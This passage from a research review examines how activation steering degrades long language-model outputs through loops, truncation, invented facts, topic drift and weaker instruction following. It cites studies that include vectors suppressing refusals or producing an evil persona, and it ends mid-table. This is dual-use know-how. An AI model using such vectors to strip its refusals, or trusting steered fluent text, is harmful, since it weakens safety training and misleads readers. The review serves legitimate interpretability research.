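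Sun and colleagues tested the role of earlier text by hiding it from a steered model. When the model could see the full context, it wrote fluently. When it could see only the previous token, it wrote repetitive fragments, and when it could see none of its own text, it produced strings such as "YouI*IIIMaybe". Any model would write badly under those conditions, so the test is weak evidence about steering in particular. It does suggest that good earlier text helps keep a steered answer coherent, which is one reason to expect the answer to get worse once that text goes bad.

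### Attention moved off the words that matter

Steering can also change which earlier words a model uses. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied this in query-space steering, which adds a vector r to the queries inside attention heads and leaves the residual stream alone. The match score between the current token and an earlier token j then changes by λ(r·kⱼ)/√d, where λ is the steering strength, kⱼ is the key and d is its length. Adding the same amount to every score would leave attention as it was, so what counts is the difference between two tokens j and m:

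λ r·(kⱼ − kₘ)/√d

Luo and colleagues found that attention heads concentrate on very few tokens. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of the attention. Steering moved attention from these tokens to the rest, and stronger steering moved more. In one example, the steered model wrote that a maths problem did not give the price of a pizza, although the problem stated it. A steered model could lose facts in the same way when writing a biography from source notes.

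In their tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a truthfulness vector in query space raised the truthfulness-times-informativeness score on TruthfulQA from 46.1 to 66.1. Average accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 75.2% to 22.5% across that vector and three others for power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility. The researchers steered all layers and heads, at whatever strength gave the highest steering score, so ordinary use would probably reduce accuracy less.

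They first tried to block every change in attention by removing from r the directions in which keys vary most. Removing directions that accounted for just 20% of the variation nearly eliminated the gain in truthfulness. Query-space steering evidently works by redirecting attention, so its benefit is hard to separate from its harm.

Their method, SKOP (steering via key-orthogonal projections), blocks only the harmful part. It collects the differences between the keys of focus tokens and those of tail tokens, finds the main directions of those differences, and removes them from r in the fifth of heads most at risk, so attention can still shift from one focus token to another. With SKOP the truthfulness score was 65.9, almost the same as before, and GSM8K accuracy recovered to 66.6%. When they tested the two parts of the vector separately in the heads at risk, the removed part caused most of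 the loss in ability and the retained part did most of the steering. These results are good evidence that lost attention causes much of the damage in query-space steering.

Luo and colleagues also tested longer contexts. They hid facts in filler text and asked the model to retrieve them, while a vector steered it to put its answer in quotation marks. The table shows the percentage of correct retrievals.

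| Context length (tokens) | Unsteered | Query steering | SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| 4K | 99.8 | 89.1 | 95.0 |
| 8K | 98.3 | 81.7 | 92.1 |
| 16K | 97.8 | 72.6 | 88.2 |

The steering also grew weaker as the context got longer. The model used the quotation marks in 88.5% of answers at 1K tokens but only 36.4% at 16K. With SKOP, it used them in 71.6% at 16K. The test covered only one model and one formatting vector, but the same push did more harm in a longer context.

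The same steering push can take more attention away from a relevant token when the context is longer. Suppose an attention head gives one relevant token 50,000 times the weight of each filler token, and steering narrows the gap between their scores by 2. This divides the ratio of their weights by e², or about 7.4. The relevant token's share of attention then falls from 98% to 87% if there are 1,000 filler tokens, and from 76% to 30% if there are 16,000.

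The filler in these tests was clean text that the model had not written, so it contained no earlier damage. Strictly speaking, the loss of attention is therefore not compounding, although it also raises the risk as an answer gets longer. It would become compounding if it led to errors that then entered the context.

Luo and colleagues leave the residual stream, where CAA and most later methods intervene, to future work. A push there changes queries and keys together. If it shifts a query by a and a key by b, the score becomes

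(q + a)·(k + b) = q·k + a·k + q·b + a·b

The last term grows with the square of the steering strength. If the program steers only the answer, the term applies to every answer token but no prompt tokens. Depending on its sign, it would shift the model's attention toward its own text or back toward the user's request. The formula ignores normalisation and how the model encodes word order, and the size of the effect in a real model would have to be measured.

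### States that no prompt can produce

Steering may also put a model into internal states that its training did not prepare it for. Mishra and colleagues proved a version of this. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a limited context can receive only finitely many prompts, so its natural activations at any given layer are a finite set of points in a continuous space. Adding a vector to one of these points almost certainly gives a point outside the set. The proof covers random vectors and vectors computed from the difference between two sets of examples, as steering vectors usually are. Even a vector designed to produce a natural activation at one token will almost certainly fail to produce one at the next.

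Tests of the claim used three models of about a billion parameters or fewer and two vectors, one that suppresses refusals and one that produces an evil persona. An algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations succeeded on natural activations but failed at the first token of steered ones. Placing up to 64 examples of compliant answers before a request eventually made the model comply, but it moved the activations further from the steered ones.

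The result has little bearing on compounding because it concerns exact equality, so even a push too small to change a single word would move the state outside the set of natural points. The theorems don't address how far a steered state lies from the nearest natural one, whether that distance grows along an answer, or whether it does any harm. Mishra and colleagues leave closeness to later work. In their own tests, the natural input nearest to a steered activation was usually the original prompt, which suggests that steering had not moved the activation far.

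The result helps with designing experiments. If the software discards a steered cache and recomputes it from the text alone, every activation is again one that text can produce, so any remaining damage must come from the text itself.

### Experiments that would separate the routes

A researcher could compare ordinary steering over a long answer with three variants that each remove one or more of the possible causes. Two of them stop the steering after several hundred tokens.

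| Run | New pushes | Steered cache | Steered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep steering | yes | yes | yes |
| Stop steering | no | yes | yes |
| Stop and recompute the cache | no | no | yes |
| Steer throughout on text written by people | yes | yes | no |

If breakdowns fall to the unsteered rate as soon as the steering stops, the new pushes caused the damage. If they continue, recomputing the cache shows whether the cache or the text was responsible. In the last row's test, the model's own words never enter the context, so if predictions worsen toward the end, the cause must be the cache or the length of the text. An unsteered run on the same text would measure the effect of length.

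Researchers have tried parts of this scheme. Zhu and Zhu stopped steering after one or five tokens, but they measured control and general ability, not the rate of breakdown in the later text. Vitenko replayed the same text with and without steering, using a reasoning vector at paragraph breaks. Sun and colleagues kept the words fixed while replacing the cache. None of the three studies used a truthfulness vector.

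Li and colleagues checked ITI on ordinary web text, which is close to the last row and did use truthfulness steering. They reported averages over the text, which can't show whether the predictions got worse further in. Splitting those averages by token position would be an easy first test, since it needs no new answers and no judge.

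## How does a single long answer break down under steering?

Under strong steering, a model can get stuck repeating a phrase, stop too early, fail to stop, or write ungrammatically. It can also keep writing fluently while inventing details that fit what the vector steers toward. These details are much harder to notice than a repeated phrase, and a reader may miss them entirely. Nearly all the evidence comes from vectors for traits other than truthfulness, such as toxicity, sentiment and refusal.

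*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, a paper from ICML 2026, studies seven behaviours relevant to AI safety in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It divides the failures of contrastive activation addition (CAA) into repetition collapse and truncation collapse, in which the answer ends too soon, and sets a numerical criterion for each. Collapse was abrupt under some conditions. The risk depended on the behaviour, the direction of steering and the strength, so a strength that is safe for one vector may not be safe for another.

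### Loops

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calls text "degenerate" if it contains recognisable words but conveys nothing coherent. Typical signs are repeated words, repeated punctuation, stray ellipses, and formatting that continues without content. Automated safety classifiers may count such text as successful steering, for example by labelling an incoherent string of violent words as harmful.

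Models also loop without steering, and changing two tokens where a loop begins often prevents it. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) measures repetition by coverage, the share of a text's tokens that belong to one recurring phrase. If a five-token phrase occurs 40 times in a 300-token answer, its coverage is 67%. The researchers generated 1,000 texts without steering, found where each loop began, replaced the first two tokens there with other likely ones, and let the model continue. With random sampling, the share of looping texts fell from 5.9% to 0.7%. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, it fell from 26.6% to 10.8%. Some of the drop under sampling may have come from redrawing the later tokens at random. Greedy decoding involves no chance, so the two changed tokens must have prevented the loop in more than half of those cases.

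Once a loop has begun, its length depends on how likely each next token is to continue it. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) describes the chance that a loop survives n more steps as a product:

P(survival) = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

Here cₖ is the probability that the k-th token continues the loop. If c stays constant, the loop lasts 1/(1 − c) tokens on average, which is 10 tokens at c = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. A vector that raises c only slightly could therefore turn a short repetition into a loop that fills the rest of the answer. This may be one reason collapse can set in abruptly.

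The sampling software also affects c. Many samplers discard unlikely tokens before choosing one. If they discard every token that would leave the loop, c becomes 1 and the loop cannot end. A repetition penalty makes leaving easier, but a strong enough preference for the loop can outweigh a capped penalty. A penalty that keeps growing eventually ends the loop. The same steered model might loop forever with one sampler and recover with another, so failure rates from studies with different samplers aren't directly comparable.

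### Answers that end too soon or not at all

A model ends its answer by generating a special end token, and steering can change the probability of that token as it can any other. If the probability rises too far, the answer stops early. A truncated answer can score well on measures of repetition because short text has fewer chances to repeat.

If the probability of stopping falls too far, the answer doesn't end. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found this failure at settings chosen to be safe. Raj used CAA to steer three behaviours (sycophancy, refusal and hallucination) in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. For each behaviour and direction, Raj looked for the setting with the largest effect that was unlikely to lower the score on any of three multiple-choice benchmarks by more than three percentage points. The models then answered 24 open questions on each behaviour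 with greedy decoding. If an answer reached the limit of 2,056 tokens, Raj reran it with a limit of 4,096.

Twelve answers, all from Llama 3.1 8B, still had not ended after more than 4,000 tokens. Seven came from the 24 questions on which steering suppressed refusal, and five from the 24 on which it amplified hallucination. Every unsteered answer ended. The questions were short, such as how to avoid paying taxes, so the twelve answers were most likely stuck in a loop.

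This breakdown was hard to detect from average scores. Across all the chosen settings, perplexity on ordinary text rose by only 6.6%. Before a judge model rated the answers, Raj also removed the endless ones and the other conditions' answers to the same questions. This keeps the comparison fair, but the judge's scores cover only questions on which the steered model could finish its answer.

### Invented details in fluent text

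A steered model can distort the facts before its writing shows any obvious damage. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, studied this in summaries, where a reader can check each statement against the source. They used 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They built each steering vector from 100 pairs of contrasting texts to control topic, sentiment, toxicity or readability. The models summarised chat conversations in one sentence, news articles in three and scientific papers in ten, with limits of 50, 150 and 300 tokens respectively. Each setting normally covered 250 documents, at steering strengths (λ) from −5 to 5.

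They measured the quality of each summary both on its own and against a reference summary, which serves as a good example. Perplexity and Distinct-2 (or Dist-2), a measure of repetition, describe the summary on its own. ROUGE counts the words and phrases it shares with the reference, and BERTScore estimates how similar the two are in meaning.

Beyond a strength of 2 in either direction, all models produced substantially worse summaries by both kinds of measure. As the strength increased, the models first invented facts that matched the steered attribute. Steering toward positive sentiment sometimes added happy events that were not in the source, and steering toward negative sentiment added unpleasant ones. The models invented more facts with the sentiment vector than with the readability vector, probably because sentiment depends on what happened and readability mostly on how the text describes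 it. At still higher strengths, the models repeated words associated with the vector.

The strength at which quality fell depended on the vector. In the Llama 8B model, similarity to the reference summaries was stable for sentiment steering between −1.5 and 1.5. With the toxicity vector, quality dropped substantially above a strength of 1, before the text became more toxic at about 2. In the 1B model, a strength of 2 raised average sentiment on news summaries from −0.08 to 0.79, but average toxicity only from 0.00 to 0.10. Braun and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, which taught the models to avoid toxic text.

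Braun and colleagues found that summaries went from invented facts to loops as the steering strength increased. They compared summaries written at different strengths, so their results don't show whether a single answer starts with inventions and ends in a loop. They identified the progression by reading the summaries. Perplexity and Distinct-2 can't detect a well-written falsehood, and a single invented event may hardly change a summary's overlap with the reference.

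### Lost grammar and lost content

In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered the tense and aspect of verbs, which are easier to check than sentiment. (Aspect marks whether an action is completed, ongoing or repeated.) They counted a sentence as degenerate if it had no verb or repeated itself too much. At the best settings, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B wrote their own sentences in the target tense, without degenerating, in 94% and 96% of cases. For aspect, the figures were 66% and 51%. When the models had to repeat or rewrite a given sentence, success ranged from 18% to 73%.

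Even when steering succeeded, it often changed the sentence's content. Given three differently worded requests for a sentence, the unsteered Llama model wrote about a sunset, a sunny sky and a new company policy. With steering toward the present tense, all three answers began "I am a 25-year-old", followed by "man" or "woman". Steered sentences were closer to the unsteered ones when the prompt supplied the content. Their average BERTScore similarity was 0.56 for free sentences, 0.69 for repetition and 0.77 for rewriting. The lowest figure is not very surprising, since a request for any sentence gives the model no content to preserve, but it does show that a tense vector also affects content.

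The researchers also varied which tokens they steered. In one test, they asked Llama to repeat "It is snowing" and pushed it toward the past tense:

| Where the vector was added | Output |
|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | It is snowing. |
| Generated token just before the verb | It was snowing. |
| First generated token of the verb | It is snowing. |
| Throughout generation | It was a day |

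Steering once, at the right word, changed only the tense. Continued steering also produced the past tense, but it dropped the mention of snow and left the sentence unfinished. Klerings and colleagues report more generally that late or extended steering can cause degeneration and changes of topic. This part of the study covered only three examples for each of two tasks, and the best point to apply a tense vector is easy to identify because it is the verb. Truthfulness has no such obvious point, since any word in a biography might be the one that makes a sentence false.

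### Directions that collapse sooner

Izawa and colleagues found that amplifying a persona trait damaged coherence sooner than suppressing it. Raj's results for refusal don't fit that pattern, because the endless answers all came from suppressing refusal. Text may break down sooner when steering works against a model's training, which would explain both findings better. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and to avoid fabrication and toxicity, and the worst results in Raj's experiment and in the summarisation study came from steering against this training.

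However, steering in the same direction as a model's training is not safe at every strength. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) reports results for a toxicity-reducing vector applied to Llama 3.1 8B on general instructions. Steering every token raised perplexity from 23.0 to 48.6, lowered Distinct-2 from 0.91 to 0.62, and raised the rate of repeated three-word sequences from 0.01 to 0.12. Truthfulness steering also goes in the same direction as training, so it may not tolerate higher strengths.

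### Larger models

Braun and colleagues found that larger models stayed coherent and faithful to the source at steering strengths that badly damaged smaller ones. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 Instruct. Its experiments used CAA with vectors for personality traits, political bias and several safety-related behaviours, including honesty, and its main results are averages over all of them.

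On multiple-choice questions, the 8B model's results improved as the steering strength rose to 2, then got worse. The 70B model kept improving up to a strength of 6. Beyond 10, the output was gibberish. On open-ended questions, a judge model's coherence scores also fell much faster for the 8B model.

These comparisons assume that one unit of strength means the same in both models. Hao and colleagues describe the 70B model's curve as a horizontally stretched version of the 8B model's, but it would also look stretched if each unit were a smaller push relative to the 70B model's activations. With vectors of equal length, Klerings and colleagues needed strengths of 5 to 25 for Llama and 100 to 250 for Qwen, whose activations are generally larger. Raj divides the size of the push by the typical size of the activations at the steered layer, which gives a better basis for comparing models.

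Some of Hao and colleagues' data conflict with this. At a strength of 2, with vectors built from 89 examples, the 8B model's score on the knowledge test MMLU rose by 3.7% relative to its baseline, while the 70B model's fell by 8.4%. With a vector built from a single example, their scores fell by 30.7% and 60.0%, respectively. The larger model stayed more coherent but lost more accuracy, so size may help a model stay coherent without preserving its knowledge.

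Hao and colleagues also report that steering worsened perplexity on almost all topics in the 8B model, even at a strength of 1. They measured the probability that the steered model assigned to answers written by the unsteered model. Those answers were already likely under the unsteered model, so almost any change to the model will make them less likely. The steered model would score worse even if it wrote equally good answers in different words. The result shows that weak steering changes what the model tends to write, but not that the writing is worse.

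### Where in the answer the damage appears

Few studies record how the text changes from its beginning to its end.

| Study | Vector | Answer length | Information about position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitenko | Less rechecking, added at paragraph breaks | Up to 6,144 tokens | Full effect up to the 50th paragraph, with falling repetition |
| Raj | Sycophancy, refusal, hallucination | Up to 4,096 tokens | Whether the answer ended |
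| Braun and colleagues | Topic, sentiment, toxicity, readability | Up to 300 tokens | None, only averages over whole summaries |
| Klerings and colleagues | Tense and aspect | One sentence | A few examples of steering different words |

The figures from *Right Token, Right Time* and the coherence scores from Hao and colleagues are also averages over whole answers.

Vitenko's steered reasoning model gave shorter answers, which could have meant that it was breaking down and stopping early, so he checked the text by position. Steering reduced the share of sixth to tenth paragraphs that began with an expression of doubt from 41.8% to 0.4%. Repetition also fell with steering but stayed flat with a random vector, so the fall was probably due to the steering vector's particular direction.

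When repetition is averaged over a whole answer, longer answers score worse even if the loop starts at the same point. A loop that starts at token 100 covers two thirds of a 300-token answer and 90% of a 1,000-token answer. An average across answers also can't distinguish mild repetition in every answer from complete collapse in a few. Researchers could avoid both problems by recording where each loop begins, as in the *FOCUS & RePAIR* experiment.

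Gao and colleagues provide indirect evidence on whether applying steering more times brings the model closer to collapse. For each choice of tokens to steer, they looked for the maximum usable strength by strengthening their steering vectors until the text became corrupted.

| Tokens steered | Maximum strength, Gemma | Maximum strength, LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
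| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

Steering every output token had the same limit as steering one token at the end of the prompt. If each steered token moved the text closer to collapse, steering every token should have had a lower limit. But the limits are round numbers, so the search was probably coarse and could have missed a moderate difference. The limit might also be lower in longer answers. Steering the whole prompt was far more damaging, perhaps because it distorts the request that every later token depends on.

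### Evidence closest to truthfulness

None of these experiments built a vector from true and false answers the way ITI does. Hao and colleagues included honesty, but their main results average it with other traits. The nearest match is Raj's hallucination vector, built from pairs of answers in which one contains a fabrication or accepts a false premise and the other is factual.

Steering away from hallucination caused no endless answers in any of the four models. It also made three of them 4 to 9 percentage points more likely to choose the true option on 150 TruthfulQA questions, while Qwen showed no clear change. The benefit did not extend to open-ended answers. A judge model rated hallucination in those answers from 0 to 4, and the average was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction. The difference is small, and nobody checked the ratings against human judgments.

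Loops are the failure most likely to carry over to truthfulness steering, because they occur even in unsteered models and with many kinds of vector. Invented details tend to match the steered attribute, so they would probably take a different form. A vector learned from TruthfulQA contrasts popular misconceptions with their corrections, so at high strength it might lead a model to deny things that are true or to correct mistakes that nobody made. In a biography, such a denial or correction could read like careful writing, and neither a coherence score nor a count of repeated phrases would flag it.

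## Does a steered model stay on topic and keep following instructions?

Language models tend to drift off topic in long texts even without steering, so a steered text has to be compared with an unsteered one of the same length. The longest such comparison comes from an art installation described in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026), in which a model wrote an endless sea story and a steering vector changed the weather in it. The vector controls style and mood rather than truthfulness, but the experiment measures topic drift over far more text than any truthfulness study.

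### An endless sea story

The story continues Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon*, in which Captain MacWhirr takes the steamer Nan-Shan through a hurricane. An artist on the team rated each of the novella's 529 paragraphs on the Beaufort scale, from 0 for calm to 12 for a hurricane. These ratings determined the target weather for each passage of the new story. The steering vector was also based on them, and is the difference between the average activations for 74 calm paragraphs and 117 stormy ones.

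The model, the three-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, began with Conrad's opening paragraph and then continued from its own output. At each step it read the latest 10 to 100 passages and wrote another of up to 150 tokens. The system prompt required it to keep every scene aboard the ship or at sea, introduce no new named characters, and write only third-person story prose. The longest runs had 8,464 steps, or up to 1.27 million tokens.

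Wei and colleagues compared four ways of producing the story:

- **Unsteered:** the model had only the system prompt.
- **Prompted:** the system prompt also described the target weather for each passage.
- **Static steering:** the program picked one of eight combinations of layer and strength, whichever had come closest to the target weather in tests on single passages. The strength stayed the same within a passage but could change from one passage to the next.
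- **Adaptive steering:** the model wrote a candidate passage with each of the eight combinations, and the program kept the one closest to the target according to a probe trained on the artist's ratings.

Control was measured with Spearman's ρ, a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings agree perfectly. A judge model also labelled each passage from the 529-step runs as clean or degenerate.

| Method | Control of the weather (ρ, runs of all lengths) | Degenerate passages (529-step runs) |
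|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | not applicable | 50% |
| Prompted | 0.36 | 44% |
| Static steering | 0.80 | 65% |
| Adaptive steering | 0.96 | 58% |

The 0.96 figure is partly circular because the probe that measured control had also chosen the passages. The artist therefore rated a shuffled sample of 156 generated passages. His ratings correlated with the targets at ρ = 0.88 for adaptive steering and 0.29 for prompting, so adaptive steering did control the output.

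Half the passages were degenerate without steering. Static steering raised that share by 15 percentage points and adaptive steering by 8, so most of the degeneration in the steered runs would probably have happened anyway. Prompting may have done best because each new weather description also gave the model another cue that the story takes place at sea.

The judge sorted the degenerate passages into three types, which could overlap. Narrative drift, in which the story leaves Conrad's world, was common under all four methods. In one passage the chief mate trudges through knee-deep snow, and in another two strangers called Kael and Lyra watch twin moons set. Incoherence, such as the word "sailors" repeated over and over, rose most under static steering. Assistant behaviour, in which the model drops the story and addresses a user, appeared almost only in the steered runs. The model apologised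 for earlier replies, asked for instructions, or refused to continue and gave a crisis line number. Violent subject matter can't fully explain this, because the prompted model was also told to write violent prose at hurricane force and rarely slipped into assistant behaviour.

The steering was fairly strong. Wei and colleagues accepted settings whose passages averaged more than 2.5 out of 5 for coherence. The eight they chose averaged 3.5, compared with 4.91 for Conrad's own paragraphs. Weaker steering would probably have added less degeneration. The sampler also used a repetition penalty of 1.2, which may have encouraged drift in every run, because a story about one ship has to keep repeating the same names.

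The labels are also uncertain. The judge rated each passage separately, so it could not detect contradictions with earlier passages or a gradual change of subject that kept the ship as its setting. When the researchers later collected clean examples for training, a second model rejected 140 of 501 passages that the judge had accepted. The differences between methods are therefore more reliable than the absolute rates.

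### Bad passages lead to more bad passages

Wei and colleagues then tested how much the earlier text matters. They took stretches of ten consecutive passages from the 529-step runs, with 200 stretches for each number of degenerate passages from zero to ten. The model wrote one new passage after each stretch. Without any intervention, 82% of the new passages were clean after a fully clean stretch, compared with 28% after a fully degenerate one.

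This is direct evidence that degeneration compounds through the model's own words. The test resembles stopping the steering and recomputing the cache, since the model appears to have read each stretch as ordinary text with no vector active. However, the 28% partly reflects how the judge defined degeneration. If the story has already moved to a snowfield, a sensible next passage will also be set in the snow, and the judge will count it as drift.

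A simple model with two states, clean and degenerate, shows what these figures could mean over a long text. Let f be the chance that a degenerate passage follows a clean one, and r the chance that a clean passage follows a degenerate one. In the long run, passages must go bad as often as they recover, so if c is the share of clean passages,

c × f = (1 − c) × r, which gives c = r / (r + f)

With f = 0.18 and r = 0.28, the long-run clean share is 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.18), or about 61%, whereas a test of single passages after clean text would give 82%. If steering lowers that 82% to 77%, f rises to 0.23 and the long-run share falls to 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.23), or about 55%. If steering also makes recovery harder, lowering r to 0.23, the long-run share falls to 50%. A five-point drop in a short test could therefore accompany an eleven-point drop in a long text.

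In this illustration, the damage levels off quickly, and a story that starts clean comes within one point of the 61% after six passages. The calculation is simplified because it assumes each passage depends only on the one before it, while the real model read at least ten. The measured rates also come from stretches that were entirely clean or entirely degenerate. When the model reads more passages, one bad passage among nine good ones should do less harm, but a long run of bad ones is harder to escape. The longest stories were much worse than the illustration predicts. In the 8,464-step runs, where the model read the last 100 passages, 79% to 92% of passages were degenerate, a range that includes the unsteered runs.

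### Filtering worked better than steering away

Wei and colleagues trained another probe to detect degenerate text from the model's activations and used it to filter the output. In the ten-passage test, the program discarded a new passage if the probe gave it more than a 50% chance of being degenerate, then tried again up to eight times. After contexts with at least two bad passages, this raised the share of clean continuations by 14.6 percentage points. The gain was 19.0 points when the context contained mostly assistant behaviour, 11.6 when it contained mostly drift and 5.3 when it contained mostly incoherence.

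They also built a steering vector that pointed from degenerate passages toward Conrad's prose. Adding it to every retry gave a gain of 13.7 points, no better than retrying without it. Applying it all the time, without the probe, gave a gain of 1.8 points (95% confidence interval −0.9 to 4.4), so it had no clear effect.

These weak settings were chosen because stronger ones made the text worse. When the model continued from degenerate text, the share of clean passages was 83% without steering, 78% at the lowest strength tested and 10% at the highest, averaged over layers and vectors. The probe, however, rated strong steering in the middle layers as a success. A probe can be misleading when the steering vector changes the activations it reads, and the same problem could arise when researchers use a truthfulness probe to check truthfulness steering.

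Adding the filter to adaptive steering helped throughout the long runs. At each step, the program rejected about three of the eight candidates before choosing the one with the right weather. With the 100-passage context, the filter cut degeneration two- to threefold in runs of three different lengths. In the 8,464-step runs, 19% to 50% of passages were degenerate, and the worst filtered run had fewer degenerate passages than the best unfiltered one.

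The filter reduced control of the weather from ρ = 0.96 to 0.79 in the 529-step runs, with most of the loss at calm targets. The weather probe often scores drifting prose as calm, so adaptive steering had met some of those targets with passages that had strayed from the story and were of little use to a reader. Truthfulness steering could have the same problem if vague or irrelevant answers score well because they contain no false statements.

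### Topic drift without a story

An essay or biography has no fixed cast whose absence would reveal drift, so researchers need another measure. *Projected Autoregression* (2026), which studies a different way of generating text, compares the content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives) in the first and last thirds of an output:

drift = 1 − (words in both thirds) / (words in either third)

On 50 prompts without steering, the average drift was above 0.88 for every generation method tested, in texts of little more than 100 tokens. Drift this high may be fairly normal. If the two thirds being compared each contain 15 different content words and share three, the drift is 1 − 3/27, or 0.89. A good biography would also score high, because it uses different words for a chemist's childhood and her last experiments, while a text that repeats one sentence throughout would score zero.

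The measure could still help researchers compare steered and unsteered answers to the same prompts, provided they also counted repetition. Otherwise, a model that steering had pushed into loops would appear to stay on topic.

A vector can also introduce new subject matter. In the sea story, women appeared mostly in calm passages even without steering, and steering toward calm made this more noticeable. Nobody had asked for passages about the captain's wife, but the model associated them with calm. The verb-tense vector of Klerings and colleagues had a similar effect on single sentences.

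### Format, length and other instructions

The sea story also shows that instructions can keep working during prolonged steering. Wei and colleagues tested several versions of the system prompt, running adaptive steering for 529 steps ten times with each. With the full prompt, the main characters accounted for 96% of mentions of people by name. Without the rules about cast, setting and writing style, they accounted for 28%, all of them mentions of MacWhirr, whom the opening paragraph introduces. When the prompt included the cast and setting rules but not the style rules, 42% of passages contained first-person narration, compared with 11% under the full prompt.

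The model received the system prompt again at every step, with at most ten passages between the instructions and the new text. In a single long essay, the instructions would get further from the new text with every sentence. The test had no unsteered version for comparison, so it shows that the instructions had an effect but not how much steering weakened that effect.

IFEval measures instruction following more directly, with rules that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Izawa and colleagues found that their persona vectors lowered IFEval scores only modestly. Steering just three attention heads generally preserved the scores better than steering the residual stream when they suppressed a trait, but steering the residual stream sometimes did less damage when they amplified harmful traits, including hallucination.

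*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) breaks the IFEval results down by type of rule. The steering targeted how models express values, using a direction that the paper links to compliance with the prompt. The table shows the percentage of rules followed at steering strengths of 0, 4 and 8.

| Type of rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 23.3 → 16.0 → 16.0 | 20.0 → 21.3 → 23.2 |
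| Length | 36.4 → 27.3 → 27.3 | 33.0 → 35.0 → 34.7 |
| Format | 52.9 → 34.4 → 36.9 | 47.0 → 44.0 → 46.2 |
| Punctuation | 81.8 → 53.0 → 37.9 | 23.0 → 21.4 → 20.5 |
| Overall | 30.3 → 15.2 → 14.6 | 28.5 → 29.2 → 30.4 |

Llama's overall score halved, while Qwen's rose slightly. A smaller Qwen model (1.5 billion parameters) fell from 20.9% to 9.6%. Even steering along a direction associated with compliance can therefore make a model worse at following simple rules, and a result from one model may not hold for another. The unsteered scores were low, so some had little room to fall.

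A steered model may be more likely to break a rule that conflicts with what the steering promotes. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reports that models given a persona had the most trouble with rules that competed with the content of the role, but did not lose their general ability to follow formats. By analogy, a truthfulness vector that encourages caveats might make it harder for a model to keep to a strict word limit but not to produce JSON, although nobody appears to have tested this.

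A program that checks rules can also miss damage to the content. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steers along a direction that affects whether the model obeys the system prompt or the user when their instructions conflict. In one example, the system prompt required every verb in the present tense. At a strength of 5, the answer passed the automatic check, but steering had turned it into a series of negations that distorted its meaning. Weaker steering gave an answer in the present tense that kept its content. A steered biography could also have the right number of paragraphs and the right headings while saying little about its subject.

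### Instructions under truthfulness and honesty vectors

The closest available measure of how truthfulness steering affects instruction following is whether answers are informative. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) steered attention heads in LLaMA2-7B-Chat, varying the strength and leaving some answers unsteered. On TruthfulQA, truthfulness kept rising as the researchers steered more heads at higher strengths, but informativeness fell. An uninformative answer usually fails to do what the user asked, so this is a loss of instruction following in a broad sense. But the answers were short, and the measure doesn't assess format or length.

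*AntiPaSTO* (2026) tested honesty steering by requiring the model to reply only "My choice: Yes" or "My choice: No". It included control questions, such as one about a favourite colour, whose answers an honesty vector should not affect. If those answers change, the vector is affecting more than honesty. Three-word replies are too short for the model to drift, but the same control could work in long answers, for example by checking whether honesty steering changes which events a biography covers.

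Honesty steering can also require a model to disobey its system prompt. In the test by Herbster and colleagues, the model has to admit a mistake even though the prompt tells it to deflect. Their coherence score covers fluency, structure and grammar, so it would not show whether the model also ignored harmless parts of the prompt, such as its assigned role or a length limit. A test could add a few harmless rules to the same prompts and count how many the steered model still follows.

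## Does honesty steering hold up over a conversation?

Herbster and colleagues ran the closest direct test, steering two models toward honesty in five-turn conversations and toward compassion in ten-turn ones. Honesty and coherence held up for all five turns. But fixed-strength steering made the models repeat themselves more than two adaptive methods did. Under compassion steering, it also made replies less coherent as the conversation went on.

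The paper has two versions with different honesty tests. The current version tests whether the model admits its own mistakes, while the earlier one tested whether it corrected a user's false beliefs, which is closer to truthfulness. The earlier version also gives more figures for individual turns.

### One constant push and two conditional ones

The classifier behind the honesty direction is a logistic regression on the average activation of each reply:

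P(honest) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·e + b)))

Here e is the averaged activation, and the classifier learns w and b. The steering direction v̂ is w scaled to length 1. For a token with activation h, the projection ρ = h·v̂ measures how far the activation lies along that direction. The classifier's decision boundary is at ρ = m, where m = −b/‖w‖, and it classifies tokens with a lower ρ as dishonest.

Three methods use this direction. In the formulas, μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average projections of the honest and dishonest replies, and σ⁺ is the standard deviation of the honest replies' projections.

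| Method | Change to the activation | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-strength steering (SwFC) | h′ = h + α(μ⁺ − μ⁻)v̂ | All |
| Target steering (StTP) | h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂, with s = μ⁺ + ασ⁺ | Only those with ρ < m |
| Mirror steering (StMP) | h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂ | Only those with ρ < m |

Target steering moves every token below the boundary to the same point, s. At α = 1, mirror steering reflects a token to the same distance on the other side of the boundary, and higher strengths push it further.

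An invented example shows how much the methods differ. Suppose the boundary is at 0, the honest and dishonest averages are at 5 and −5, and the target is at 15. With α = 4 for the fixed and mirror methods, three tokens would move as follows:

| Projection before steering | Fixed | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
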